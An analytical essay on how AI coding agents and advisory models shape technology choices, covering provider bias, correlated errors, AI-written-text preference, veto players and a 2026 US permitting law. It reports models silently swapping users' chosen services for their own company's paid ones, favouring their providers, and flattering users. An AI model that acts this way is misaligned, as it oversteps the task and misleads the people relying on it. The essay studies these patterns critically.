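In *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*, Ong and Vikati (2026) put 100 questions such as "i need a database, what should i use" to Claude Code in four small new projects. The questions covered 20 categories of tool, and none named a product. They repeated the questions three times with each of three Anthropic models and got 2,430 responses, of which 2,073 had a clear main choice. GitHub Actions, which tests and releases code automatically, accounted for 94 per cent of the choices in its category (152 of 162), and the payment company Stripe accounted for 91 per cent in its category (64 of 70). The most common choice overall, in 252 cases (about 12 per cent), was for Claude Code to write its own solution, such as a login system, instead of using a product.

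Stripe may well be the best choice for a small web business, and the study cannot separate a tool's quality from how often it appears in a model's training data. A change between models is more revealing. In one JavaScript project, Sonnet 4.5 chose Prisma, a database tool, 79 per cent of the time. Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released a few months later, chose Prisma's newer rival Drizzle every time. Prisma is unlikely to have become that much worse in that time, though the older model may have known too little about Drizzle.

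Armature ran 16,893 sessions with Claude Code, Cursor and OpenAI's Codex. According to Pinggy's *What AI Coding Agents Pick When You Let Them Choose Your Stack* (2026), Armature published results from 5,292 of them. The simulated users ranged from beginners who described a symptom to engineers at large companies with compliance rules. Given the same task, all three agents chose the same vendor in only 42 per cent of cases. For a voice feature, Claude Code chose Twilio, Codex chose OpenAI's own service and Cursor chose Vapi, but a developer who uses only one agent would see only that agent's choice.

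The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Ong and Vikati's three models had the same top tool in 18 of 20 categories, but all three came from one company. The studies also counted different things. Neon accounted for 66 per cent of database choices in Armature's study, whereas Claude Code's usual answer in Ong and Vikati's tests was PostgreSQL, free database software that Neon and many other companies host.

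Both sets of researchers have a commercial interest in the subject. Armature sells services that help tool makers get coding agents to choose their products. Ong's company, Amplifying (2026), sells tool makers measurements of how often agents choose their products and advice on improving the result. Both companies gain if tool makers believe that agents control the market, which is more reason to doubt their forecasts than their counts. Some of Armature's details suggest that agents choose sensibly. For example, agents often chose Postmark over Mailgun, another email service, after reading that Mailgun's free plan kept records for only one day.

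### Models that favour particular suppliers

In *The Invisible Hand*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2025) tested seven models for provider bias, a systematic preference for particular companies' products or services. They gave the models 17,014 coding prompts covering 30 uses, such as speech recognition and cloud hosting. They measured how concentrated each model's choices were with the Gini index, which is 0 when a model uses every provider equally often and approaches 1 when it uses only one of many. The median score was 0.80, which is what a model would score if it always picked the same provider out of five.

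Popularity explains only part of this. In the cloud hosting prompts, Amazon's services appeared in more than 30 per cent of the code, close to its 32 per cent market share. Microsoft's appeared in 2 per cent, although its share was 23 per cent.

Models also replaced services that users had already chosen, in 11,582 of 571,057 responses (2 per cent). They did so most often when asked to debug code or translate it into another programming language. Zhang and colleagues began the study after Gemini 1.5 Flash, asked to fix a bug, replaced one researcher's free speech recognition tool with a paid Google service. When they showed people code with such replacements, 87 per cent accepted it without noticing the change. Explicitly telling models to keep the existing service cut the replacement rate by about 20 percentage points on a set of prompts that included many known to trigger replacements,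 but users have to know about the problem to give this instruction.

Familiarity may explain some of these preferences. In *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages*, Twist, Harman and colleagues (2025) asked eight models to start five projects for which Python is a poor fit, such as a trading platform that must respond very quickly. Python was still the most common choice in 23 of the 40 combinations of model and project. The researchers also asked each model which programming language would be best for each project. The model's first recommendation matched the language it had used most in only 7 of the 40 combinations. A model's advice is therefore a poor predictor of which technology it will use when nobody specifies one.

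These two studies used models that companies have since replaced, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Catal, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?*, tested newer ones and asked whether they favour services from the companies behind them. The team compared ten models linked to Google, OpenAI and Microsoft, Amazon, IBM or Alibaba with three from DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI, which had no services in the test. Each model wrote code for 20 jobs that several providers could do, such as storing passwords and keys. For each job, the bias score is

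share of the model's code that uses its own company's services − share of the unaffiliated models' code that uses them,

and the researchers average it over the jobs. The subtraction removes any preference that all models share, such as a liking for the market leader.

When the models wrote one piece of code at a time, six of the ten had significant positive scores. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest, at 18.8 percentage points. When the models worked as agents and built a project of ten files, all seven affiliated models tested this way had positive scores. Gemini 2.5 Flash's score rose to 39.2 points, and the score for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini rose from 7.9 to 18.2. Showing them a list of alternatives reduced the bias in some models and increased it in others.

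Early choices also tended to persist. When Gemini 2.5 Flash used Google in the first file, Google accounted for 90.3 per cent of the provider choices in four later files whose tasks did not depend on it. This partly reflects how often the model chose Google anyway. Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus is better evidence of persistence. It began with Alibaba in only 4.5 per cent of runs, but in those runs Alibaba accounted for 77.8 per cent of the later provider choices. The estimate is rough because it is based on about nine runs out of 200. A human engineer might also prefer one supplier, to have one account and one bill.

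Catal and colleagues did not test any Anthropic models, and they measured what the code contained but not the reasons for it. A Google model may simply have trained on more Google documentation. But some preferences are built into the product. Amplifying (2026) found that Dots, an OpenAI agent, publishes the apps it builds to OpenAI's platform by default.

### What happens in established projects

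Most of these tests gave the model a free choice, often in a new project. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2025) looked instead at real work, in 26,760 pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) that five coding agents had submitted to popular open-source projects. Only 345 (1.3 per cent) added a new dependency, meaning outside software that the project would then rely on, so an agent working in an established project mostly uses what people have already chosen. The agents also drew on 3,988 different outside libraries, far more variety than the laboratory studies would suggest.

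The maintainers of these projects could still say no. They had accepted 57.4 per cent of the pull requests that added a dependency, compared with 72.5 per cent of all the agents' pull requests, although some of the rest may have been awaiting a decision. Watanabe, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Use of Agentic Coding*, found that maintainers accepted 83.8 per cent of 567 pull requests written with Claude Code and made no changes to 54.9 per cent of those, or about 46 per cent of the total. Acceptance rates alone don't show whether the code was good or the checking was light. Open-source maintainers also expect to review strangers' work, whereas a beginner's app may get no review.

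### Releases that expand automatically

In a staged rollout, a company first gives the new version of a product to a small share of users, perhaps 1 per cent. Software compares them with users of the old version. If chosen metrics such as crashes and completed purchases stay within set limits, the software expands the release to 5 per cent, then 25, then everyone. If any don't, it stops the release or restores the old version. This doesn't require AI. In 2018, Google and Netflix published Kayenta, a tool that automates the comparison.

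Staged rollouts prevent a great deal of harm. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update without staging it, crashing about 8.5 million Windows computers. Releasing the update to 1 per cent of those computers first would probably have revealed the fault within minutes.

But a rollout can only respond to harm that its metrics capture. A bank might add a face check to its app and set the rollout to stop if successful log-ins fall by more than one percentage point. If the check wrongly locks out 30 per cent of customers over 85, who make up 1 per cent of users, log-ins fall by only 0.3 points (0.01 × 0.30), and the software expands the release to everyone. Tracking log-ins by age could reveal the problem, but somebody would first have to think of age as a risk. A two-week rollout would also miss harm that takes a year to appear and harm to people who don't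 use the product, such as the residents of a quiet street that a navigation app fills with traffic.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT excessively flattering. Users in a small trial had liked the new version, and none of the company's pre-release evaluations specifically tracked flattery. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway and withdrew it within days. The people who decided to release it had at least heard the testers' concern. In a rollout that expands automatically, such a concern has no effect unless somebody has the authority to pause the release.

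AI agents have begun to take part in software releases, but in the documented cases they do not control them. Armature quotes the hosting company Vercel as saying in April 2026 that coding agents had initiated more than 30 per cent of its deployments. A deployment may be only a private preview, and an agent that starts one does not necessarily decide how many people will receive it. In Ong and Vikati's tests, Claude Code often wrote its own feature flags, which turn a feature on for some users, including code for releasing a feature to a chosen percentage of them. A person could still set that percentage. No known public data show how often AI agents decide by themselves to expand a release.

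### Agents that buy

There is little public evidence of AI agents making purchases for companies. In a 2021 pilot, Walmart used a chatbot from the company Pactum to negotiate terms with 89 existing suppliers and reached agreement with 64 per cent of them. The chatbot did not choose new technology. In 2025 Anthropic let Claude run a small shop in its office for about a month. Claude stocked tungsten cubes after an employee asked for one, sold them at a loss, and lost money overall.

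Simulations suggest how such agents might buy if companies gave them more freedom. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), agents tended to accept the first adequate offer, and the second and third offers often had acceptance rates of 0 to 7 per cent. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) also found a strong preference for the first option, in a test of how much extra an agent would pay for a product with a particular marketing cue. An agent that takes the first adequate offer makes little use of a buyer's main power over a supplier, which is the ability to go elsewhere.

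*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) found that a product's position on the page strongly affected whether agents bought it. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official version, the model's preference switched from the bottom row to the top, and simulated sales moved between products. A company that had tested its buying agent before the update would have had to retest it to discover the change.

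### Whether anyone has lost a veto

The public has lost little here, because it never had a say in which database a company used. Laws that protect people, such as limits on what a bank may do with customers' data, apply no matter who chose the software. The beginner with the travel app has probably gained, because Claude Code gave them a recommendation with reasons, and without an agent they might have used the first database they found.

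People are most likely to lose the power to refuse a technology inside companies. An engineer who compared three databases might have found that one stored data abroad, or that the company didn't need a new database. If an agent makes the choice, the first person to see it may be a colleague who reviews the finished code. That colleague knows the code works but may not ask why it uses this supplier, and by then switching suppliers means rewriting some of the code. None of these studies compared companies before and after they adopted agents, so how often this happens is unknown.

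Code that agents write could also escape review. Ong and Vikati (2026) repeated their test with Anthropic's Fable 5 in July and reported in *What Fable Actually Chooses* that custom code made up 21.4 per cent of its choices, compared with 11 per cent for Sonnet 4.5. Buying a login service normally triggers a security review and a budget request, but a login system that an agent writes has no supplier to investigate or invoice to approve, even though a flaw in it could expose every customer's account. Such a system does let the company avoid depending on an outside supplier, and some may be good.

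A model update can also change many choices at once. Developers who let Claude Code choose would have switched from Prisma to Drizzle when they updated to the newer model, without comparing the two tools. Before agents, Drizzle's makers would have had to persuade those developers separately, and each could have refused. Ong and Vikati's experiment cannot show whether real use of Prisma fell as a result.

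### Private controls that remain

Companies can still restrict what agents install. *The AI Agent Race At the Top of the Stretch* (2026) describes "control planes", management systems that determine which models and tools an agent may use, what it can access and who is accountable. Some firms also let developers install software only from an approved list. This works even if nobody reads the agent's reasoning, because any unlisted software fails to install. Someone still has to evaluate each product before adding it to the list, so how well this works depends on how much time the security team has.

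A project can also contain a file of instructions for agents. Ong's *How AI Coding Agents Actually Choose Your Stack* gives the example of a single line that tells the agent which tool to use for one part of an app. Suppliers use similar files, such as Vercel's set of more than 40 rules for how agents write code, which a developer can install with one command. A company that installs a supplier's rules without reading them may give the supplier some of the control that the company's own file was meant to provide.

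Creating an account is another check, though almost by accident, because a person has to agree to the supplier's terms and sometimes enter a card number. In one project, Fable 5 wrote its own login system because Supabase, a database and login service, "needs an account and API keys only you can create". Ong and Vikati advise suppliers to remove this obstacle because it drives away customers. If suppliers do, some companies will lose the last step at which a person has to agree.

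Liability works mainly after something has gone wrong. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger its chatbot misinformed about fares, and rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A company that expects to pay for its agent's mistakes has a reason to check the agent's choices, but the person who was harmed has to discover the cause and bring a claim. Insurers can intervene earlier by demanding precautions or refusing cover. Since January 2026 American insurers have had standard wording they can add to general liability policies to exclude harm from generative AI. No one has published a count of the products companies have held back because they could not insure them.

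App stores come closest to a licensing agency. Apple reviews apps before listing them in its store, and in 2024 it rejected about 1.9 million of 7.8 million submissions. Its reviewers can see how an app behaves on a phone but usually not which database runs on the developer's servers. Websites don't go through this review, so the travel app's author could publish it as a website without anyone else's approval.

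## When several institutions consult the same models

An update to a coding agent's model can move many developers from one product to another at once. Public institutions that rely on the same model could likewise change direction together. The FDA's assistant, Elsa, and the Transportation Department's rule-writing tool both run on versions of Google's Gemini. The two agencies seldom decide about the same product, and no known public record shows how often all the bodies reviewing a proposal rely on one model. But a driverless taxi service may need approval from a safety regulator, a city council and a ministry. If all three consult the same model, their approvals may reflect little more than one judgement.

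James Madison argued in the *Federalist Papers*, the essays defending the US Constitution, that a second chamber protects against bad laws in proportion to "the dissimilarity of the two bodies" (quoted in Tsebelis 2002, *Veto Players*). *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (Tsebelis 2000) gives a French example. The president's power to refuse to sign government ordinances makes no difference when the president and the parliamentary majority belong to the same camp. But when the Socialist president François Mitterrand faced a right-wing majority, he refused to sign, and the majority had to put the same measures through parliament as ordinary laws.

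### Three veto players and one adviser

In Tsebelis's spatial model, each veto player has an ideal policy, which is a point on a scale, and accepts a proposal only if it is closer to that point than the status quo is. The winset is the range of proposals that every player would accept. If there are none, the status quo stays.

The speed of a driverless taxi rollout can be rated from 0 (a ban) to 10 (everywhere at once). The status quo is a small trial, at 2. The regulator's ideal is 1, the council's is 5 and the ministry's is 8. The regulator is only one point away from the status quo, so it accepts nothing faster than 2. Because the council and the ministry accept nothing slower than 2, no change satisfies all three, and the trial stays as it is.

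Now suppose all three consult the same AI adviser, which favours a speed of 8, and each moves its ideal halfway there.

| Veto player | Ideal before | Accepts before | Ideal after | Accepts after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | 1 | 0 to 2 | 4.5 | 2 to 7 |
| Council | 5 | 2 to 8 | 6.5 | 2 to 10 |
| Ministry | 8 | 2 to 10 | 8 | 2 to 10 |

Every proposal between 2 and 7 now passes. The three veto players still have the same legal powers, but the council and the ministry accept everything the regulator accepts, so only the regulator's veto affects the outcome.

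This result applies Tsebelis's model and is not a finding about real agencies. The theory takes the players' ideals as given, and the adviser is an addition to it. The result also depends on how far the advice moves the players. If each moves a fraction *f* of the way to 8, the regulator's ideal becomes 1 + 7*f*. That stays at or below the status quo until *f* exceeds one seventh, so with a pull of 10 per cent the regulator still blocks any higher speed. A pull of 25 per cent lets through speeds up to 3.5. If the regulator ignores the adviser, nothing passes, however far the other two move.

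A cautious adviser can have the opposite effect. Suppose the regulator's ideal had started at 4. Without advice, the three would have accepted any speed between 2 and 6. An adviser that favoured a ban and pulled every ideal halfway to 0 would leave them at 2, 2.5 and 4. The regulator would then prefer the existing trial to any change, so nothing would pass. Tsebelis does not assume that a system is better because it is hard to change. That depends on whether the status quo is worth keeping. Likewise, whether the taxi adviser did harm depends on whether it was right about the taxis.

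In the model, it also matters who writes the proposal, because an agenda setter who can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer picks its favourite point in the winset. After the advice in the first example, the regulator would propose a speed of 4.5 and the ministry a speed just under 7. Before the advice, no proposal could pass, so writing it gave neither of them an advantage. An adviser that widens the winset therefore gives more power to whoever writes the draft. If officials have the AI system that advises them write the draft too, the system can influence both what the institutions will accept and which of the acceptable options they see.

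### Five reviewers and one error

Institutions can also differ over facts, such as whether an application contains a dangerous flaw. Suppose five reviewers work independently and each misses a certain kind of flaw 30 per cent of the time. All five miss it only 0.24 per cent of the time (0.3^5). If they all repeat the judgement of one source with the same miss rate, they all miss the flaw 30 per cent of the time. Even if they rely on the shared source for only one file in ten and work independently on the rest, they all miss the flaw about 3.2 per cent of the time, about 13 times as often as fully independent reviewers would.

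A sufficiently good shared tool can make up for this when there are few reviewers. A tool that missed 5 per cent of flaws would do better than two independent reviewers, who together would miss 9 per cent, but worse than three, who would miss 2.7 per cent.

Sharing a judgement also means that fewer good proposals meet mistaken objections. If five independent reviewers each wrongly object to a sound proposal 10 per cent of the time, at least one objects 41 per cent of the time. With one shared judgement, the figure stays at 10 per cent. Someone who thinks vetocracy is the bigger problem might welcome that trade-off.

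### How often different models fail together

Concern about shared algorithms is older than chatbots. The term "algorithmic monoculture" borrows from farming, where planting a single variety raises yields but leaves every field open to the same disease. In 2021 the computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan modelled employers that all rank job applicants with the same algorithm, and showed that the employers could end up with worse hires overall even if the algorithm was more accurate than any employer's own judgement. Later researchers worried that a shared algorithm would reject the same applicants everywhere. When institutions review a technology, the danger is the reverse, that they all approve it for the same bad reason.

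Institutions that buy different models may still get the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared pairs of models using multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. It counted only questions that both models got wrong, because two good models will often agree simply by being right. On the leaderboard with 71 models, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On the other, with 349 models, the figures were 42 per cent and 13 per cent. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. Some of this agreement may come from the questions, since a tempting wrong answer can mislead anyone.

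The same researchers simulated a job market in which 20 employers each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the employers had ranked people at random, about 0.3 per cent of applicants would have received no interview. When they used a variety of language models, about 20 per cent received none. Some of those applicants were probably unsuitable for the job. In another simulation, applicants who found work got jobs they liked better when all employers used one model, because several employers wanted the same people and those people could choose.

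Newer models still share errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge which of two answers was better. On 400 pairs of answers, the models were right 91 to 93 per cent of the time. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same mistakes together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. A standard formula converts *n* judges with an average error correlation ρ into an equivalent number of independent ones:

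*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × ρ).

By this formula, these three models are worth about 1.4 independent ones. Three models from Google had a lower correlation, 0.42, so buying from three companies offered no obvious protection. Adding more models soon stops helping, because the result can never exceed 1/ρ, which is about 1.8 at a correlation of 0.56. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested rough numerical estimates and found that 30 estimates from different models were worth about 1.65 independent ones.

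When several reviewers can each veto a technology, the most important number is how often they all miss the same flaw. This cannot be calculated from the average correlation between pairs of reviewers. Suppose there are three reviewers and four equally common kinds of flaw. All three reviewers miss the first kind, and each also misses a different one of the other three kinds. Each reviewer then misses half the flaws, and any two reviewers both miss a quarter, as they would if they were independent. But all three also miss that same quarter, twice the 12.5 per cent expected if the three were fully independent.

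Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems. All of the models failed the same 17 problems (5.2 per cent), about 2.5 times what the correlations between models would predict. With only 17 problems, a few mistakes in the answer key would change the figure noticeably.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a test that comes closer to an official's work. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3 per cent of the time, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model, but at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions. A majority vote discards a correct answer that only one model gives, but an institution with a veto can act on it. If 15 institutions each had a veto and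 used a different model, they might therefore catch nearly every error, though they would also block many sound proposals.

### Preferences that models share

Models can also share a preference when there is no right answer. In *AI-AI Bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2024) asked models to choose a product for a client from written descriptions. Each product had one description written by a person and one by a language model. The experiment also covered scientific papers and, in the final 2025 version, films. In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, Żatuchin (2026) rebuilt the final results from 21,828 choices by five models. Every model chose AI-written product descriptions more often than human judges did, by 26 to 59 percentage points. The models chose GPT-4's descriptions 77 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 36 per cent for people.

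Żatuchin also tested whether each model favoured its own writing. A model's own text gained only 1.9 percentage points on average (95 per cent interval −0.8 to 4.6), so the models seem to have had similar preferences. If models used in government share those preferences, a company that has AI write its application could gain an advantage with several agencies at once, even if each uses a different model.

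That conclusion calls for caution because the experiment used models from GPT-4's generation, and their choice often depended on which description came first. In the 2024 version, people also preferred GPT-4's summaries of scientific papers to the originals 60 per cent of the time, so some of the models' preference may reflect better writing. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) tested whether models favour résumés they wrote themselves, and got a different result on self-preference. An early abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Do LLMs favor outputs created by themselves?* (2025), reported a bias of 68 to 88 per cent against résumés by people. It also reported that models preferred their own résumés to those by other models, but gave no figure. If that second preference also holds for regulatory applications, agencies with different models would disagree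 more than Żatuchin's result suggests.

The preference most relevant to technology adoption is for AI itself. Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026), in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, asked 11 models for five recommendations on what to study, where to invest, which career to follow or what kind of company to start. AI appeared in 75 per cent of the lists, usually in first place. That may have been good advice, so the researchers also asked for salary estimates, which they could check. The models overestimated salaries by 11.0 per cent for AI jobs and by 3.5 per cent for closely matched other jobs, and all 11 overestimated more for the AI jobs. Changing only the job title to one related to AI raised the predicted salary by about 10 per cent, but the real difference between matched jobs was 2.7 per cent.

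This resembles the shared bias in the taxi example, with AI as the technology that every adviser favours. But predicting a salary is very different from deciding whether a hospital should buy a diagnostic system, and nobody has shown that the same bias affects advice to regulators or public buyers.

### Advice that training puts out of reach

A vendor can also limit which recommendations its customers receive. Park, whose experiment found that training had made Llama less able to change its recommendations, calls the range of recommendations a system can still produce its "behavioural feasible set". The system's default is the probability that it recommends each option when the question is worded neutrally. The feasible set contains every set of probabilities within a distance κ of that default. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability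 distribution departs from another. The vendor's training largely determines κ.

Suppose a system recommends one of two options with probability *p* by default, where *p* is more than a half. A change of context can make it favour the other option only if κ is greater than

−½ × ln(4*p*(1 − *p*)).

This threshold rises as the default becomes more certain, from 0.51 when *p* is 0.9 to 1.61 when *p* is 0.99.

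Customers cannot observe κ, so Park tested how the systems' recommendations changed under pressure. In one scenario, tests at a food factory show contamination that is below the legal limit but rising. The company can keep producing and monitor the problem, or halt production until it finds the source. Park first asked for a recommendation with no further context, then added pressure, such as the possibility that the company would soon go bankrupt. Across all the scenarios, Llama without the extra training abandoned its initial recommendation of the more cautious or ethical option in 20 of 30 tests. The trained version did so in 5 of 57, a small GPT-5 model in 15 of 60 and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 1 of 60. Neither commercial model changed its recommendation in the scenarios about physical safety or honesty.

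That is reassuring when the decision is whether to sell contaminated food. It also means a shared adviser will not necessarily push institutions towards faster adoption. If agencies all consulted models like these, they might all become more cautious, as the taxi regulators did when their adviser favoured a ban.

Training also changed whose interests came first. When Park asked Llama to rank the groups that a business decision affects, the untrained version put shareholders first in 69 per cent of its answers and customers first in 8 per cent. After training, it put shareholders first in 28 per cent and customers first in 42 per cent. An official who reads one recommendation at a time is unlikely to notice such a shift, which would affect the recommendations given to every institution using that version.

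The experiment added only a sentence or two of pressure, so it supports a narrower claim than Park's conclusion that better prompting cannot solve this problem. A real agency might supply test results and legal arguments, which could influence a model more. In scenarios about harm to third parties, the GPT model changed its recommendation in seven of nine tests and Claude in one, so two agencies with different suppliers could get different advice.

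### Where disagreement may survive

Different models do not always give the same advice. The coding agents that Armature tested often chose different vendors for the same task. Hossain and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.07) between the errors of leading models and those of smaller open models. But the small models were right only about two thirds of the time, so an agency would have to accept a weaker adviser to get a more independent one. Six leading models were equivalent to 1.9 independent judges, and adding five small models raised that to 3.8. The larger group's majority vote, however, was slightly less accurate than that of GPT, Claude and Grok alone.

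Using models from different suppliers is not a reliable way to get independent judgments. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a model from Google's Gemma family and one from the Qwen family made more similar errors than two Qwen models of different sizes. Adding a second model helped most when one model was reluctant to reach a verdict and the other was decisive. The study compared only six arrangements, so its findings are only a tentative guide to choosing a second model.

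Institutions might preserve more disagreement by giving the models different instructions. Hossain and colleagues found that judges using two different styles of prompt shared as many errors as judges using the same style, at least on their main set of questions. But both styles asked which answer was better, and institutions could ask different questions. A safety regulator could ask a model for the strongest reasons to refuse a taxi service, while a ministry could ask how many people would use it.

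Institutions also hold different evidence. A regulator may have confidential crash data that the city council never sees, and the council may know which junctions confuse drivers. In the tests of correlated errors, every model received the same material, so the results probably overstate how similar the advice would be when each institution supplies its own records. The overstatement would be smaller if all the institutions relied on the applicant's summary.

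Human reviewers were never fully independent either. They attend the same universities, read the same journals and follow the same professional fashions. Several countries allowed thalidomide to be sold decades before regulators could consult AI. The relevant comparison is therefore between the errors reviewers already share and those they would share after consulting AI.

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, tried to make that comparison with 568 questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website. The errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, which Spiro contrasts with the 0.1 to 0.3 typical of human forecasters. The contrast is weaker than it looks because Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for everyone. Two forecasters who answered 50 per cent to every question would have perfectly correlated errors without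 sharing any particular misconception. The human figures also come from earlier research, not from these questions.

Spiro's evidence about people is more useful. Before ChatGPT's launch, human forecasters already tended to be too confident about the same subjects as the models, such as technology, which suggests that the models learned some of their biases from people. That comparison covers only five subjects. Spiro then followed 179 questions that were open both before and after the launch. Human forecasts moved towards the models' answers, but their general movement towards the truth was enough to explain this.

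The test had only a 23 per cent chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated, so it may have missed some influence. Metaculus forecasters were far more accurate than any of the three models, so they had little reason to defer to them. Officials with a backlog and no record of their own accuracy might defer more. No known study has followed several agencies before and after they adopted the same model to see whether their decisions became more alike.

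## Other causes of lost veto points, and veto points that still work

Even if a study found that agencies refused fewer projects after adopting AI, the AI might not be the reason. A legislature can abolish a ground for refusal, and a government can shorten the time for review. An agency that loses its specialists becomes worse at examining applications whether or not it uses AI. The FDA and the Transportation Department both lost thousands of employees around the time they adopted AI.

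### The permitting law of December 2026

On 3 December 2026 President Trump signed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which changes how the federal government reviews energy and infrastructure projects and how opponents can challenge them. Two Republican and two Democratic senators had introduced it on 30 September. The Senate passed it 62 to 33 (Focal News, *Senate Passes Bipartisan Energy Permitting Bill Overhauling Environmental Reviews*, 2026), and the House passed it in the week of the signing.

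Much of the law concerns the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), under which federal agencies must study the environmental effects of a major decision before making it. NEPA never let anyone forbid a project, but opponents could sue over a careless study, and a court could cancel the permit until the agency did the study properly. The threat of that delay gave opponents a partial veto.

As introduced, the bill gave agencies one year for an environmental assessment and two for a full impact statement, according to Planetizen's *Senate bill would ‘overhaul’ environmental permitting laws* (2026). A 2023 law had already set limits of that length. The changes to lawsuits went further. According to Bookbinder's critical memo on the October text, *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026* (2026), opponents would have 150 days to sue instead of six years, and could sue only over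 an issue they had raised themselves during the review. A court that found the study inadequate could send it back to the agency, but the permit would stay in force in the meantime.

Bookbinder thinks the 150-day limit matters less than it seems, because opponents nearly always sue promptly anyway. Bookbinder objects instead to courts losing the power to cancel permits, which leaves an agency little reason to do a careful study. But Bookbinder concedes that courts had already become reluctant to cancel permits, since agencies usually reached the same decision the second time. The Supreme Court reinforced that reluctance in 2025, when it told judges to defer substantially to agencies over what a NEPA review covers.

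Inquisitr's *Trump permitting law cuts window to sue over energy projects* (2026) reports that the signed law keeps the 150-day limit. Geman (2026), in *President Trump signs landmark infrastructure permitting bill*, confirms that it restricts lawsuits and the scope and length of reviews. Congress may have changed other details after October. Law360's *Permit Bill Speeds Up Project Fights With Appeals Court Push* reports that lawyers doubted that sending more cases straight to appeals courts would guarantee faster results.

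Supporters wanted to build things sooner. The White House's *President Trump Signs Landmark Permitting Reform to Cut Energy Bills* (2026) presents the law as a way to make energy cheaper, and Portuondo (2026), in *Trump signs permitting bill into law*, reports the administration's claim that the law will unlock $1.5 trillion of energy investment. Renewable energy companies and many unions also came to support the bill. Wind and solar developers had struggled with barriers the Trump administration put up, and wanted protection for permits they already held. An agency's power to withdraw a permit is a veto point, and these supporters thought the government was misusing it. Their complaint resembles the one about vetocracy, except that the obstruction came from the government.

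Environmental groups disagreed about how much good the bill would do. The Center for Biological Diversity's *185 Groups Slam Permitting Bill’s Sweetheart Deal for Data Centers* (2026) announced a joint letter that called it a "back-door deal" for AI data centres. Earthjustice's *Guide to the Impacts of the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act* (2026) welcomed the bill's electricity grid provisions but objected that it would make many federal permits irreversible, even if a later administration found that they had been issued illegally. Harm can continue when nobody has to review an early approval, as happened with leaded petrol.

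AI contributed to this loss of veto points because data centres have pushed up demand for electricity, which gave Congress a reason to remove the powers. Congress did so openly, in a recorded vote, and a later Congress can restore them. This differs from the way the argument about delegation predicts that AI would contribute.

The law could still encourage agencies to delegate reviews to AI. An agency with a firm deadline and too few staff has good reason to let AI draft its reviews. If a developer cannot lose its permit because of a bad review, the agency also has less reason to check the draft. Nobody can test this yet, because agencies have only begun to work out how to apply the law.

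### Local refusals of data centres

Most opponents of data centres keep the powers they had before the new US permitting law. Liu, Thornton and Stock (2026) explain in *Data Center Opponents Won't Be Thwarted by New US Permitting Law* that developers build the vast majority of data centres on private land and need permission from state and local authorities. The law weakens some state powers, including the power to challenge projects over water quality, but does not change zoning.

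Voters have been using those powers. On 3 November 2026 they favoured limiting data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, approving 27 that restricted or opposed development and rejecting 13 that would have helped it, according to a Ballotpedia count reported in *New zoning laws threaten data center construction across US* (Giella, 2026). In Trenton, Ohio, about 80 per cent voted to ban data centres that need more than 25 megawatts of power. Prologis, a developer that was already building a 250-megawatt data centre there, sued nine days after the vote, arguing that its permits and spending gave it a right to finish. Austria's voters stopped a completed reactor in 1978, but if the court agrees with Prologis, Trenton's vote will have come too late to stop this project.

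Other places have acted before anyone applied to build a data centre. *Briefing 09/24/2026* (Data Center Watch, 2026) describes an 18-month pause in Santa Fe County, New Mexico, while officials write land-use rules. Harpersville, Alabama, adopted a six-month pause without a proposal. Independence County, Arkansas, which was short of water, banned new data centres through 2031. New York has a statewide moratorium on the largest ones. A pause meets two of the four conditions for refusal by giving officials time and a chance to learn about the technology. It also offers a practical answer to the Collingridge dilemma, since a town can change its rules easily before a developer has spent anything.

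Data Center Watch, a project of the AI intelligence company 10a Labs, has tried to count the projects affected. Its first report, *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, gives $18 billion of blocked projects and $46 billion of delayed ones up to March 2025. Data Center Watch's *Q3-Q4 2025 UPDATE* gives at least $156 billion for all of 2025, and its *Q1 2026* (2026) lists 75 projects worth about $130 billion in the first quarter of 2026 alone. TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) reports that the figures fell to 45 projects and $68 billion in the second quarter.

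Liu and colleagues give a total of $198 billion for the first half of 2026, which matches the sum of the two quarters. But they count at least 106 projects for the same period, while the quarterly counts add up to 120. Neither account explains the difference.

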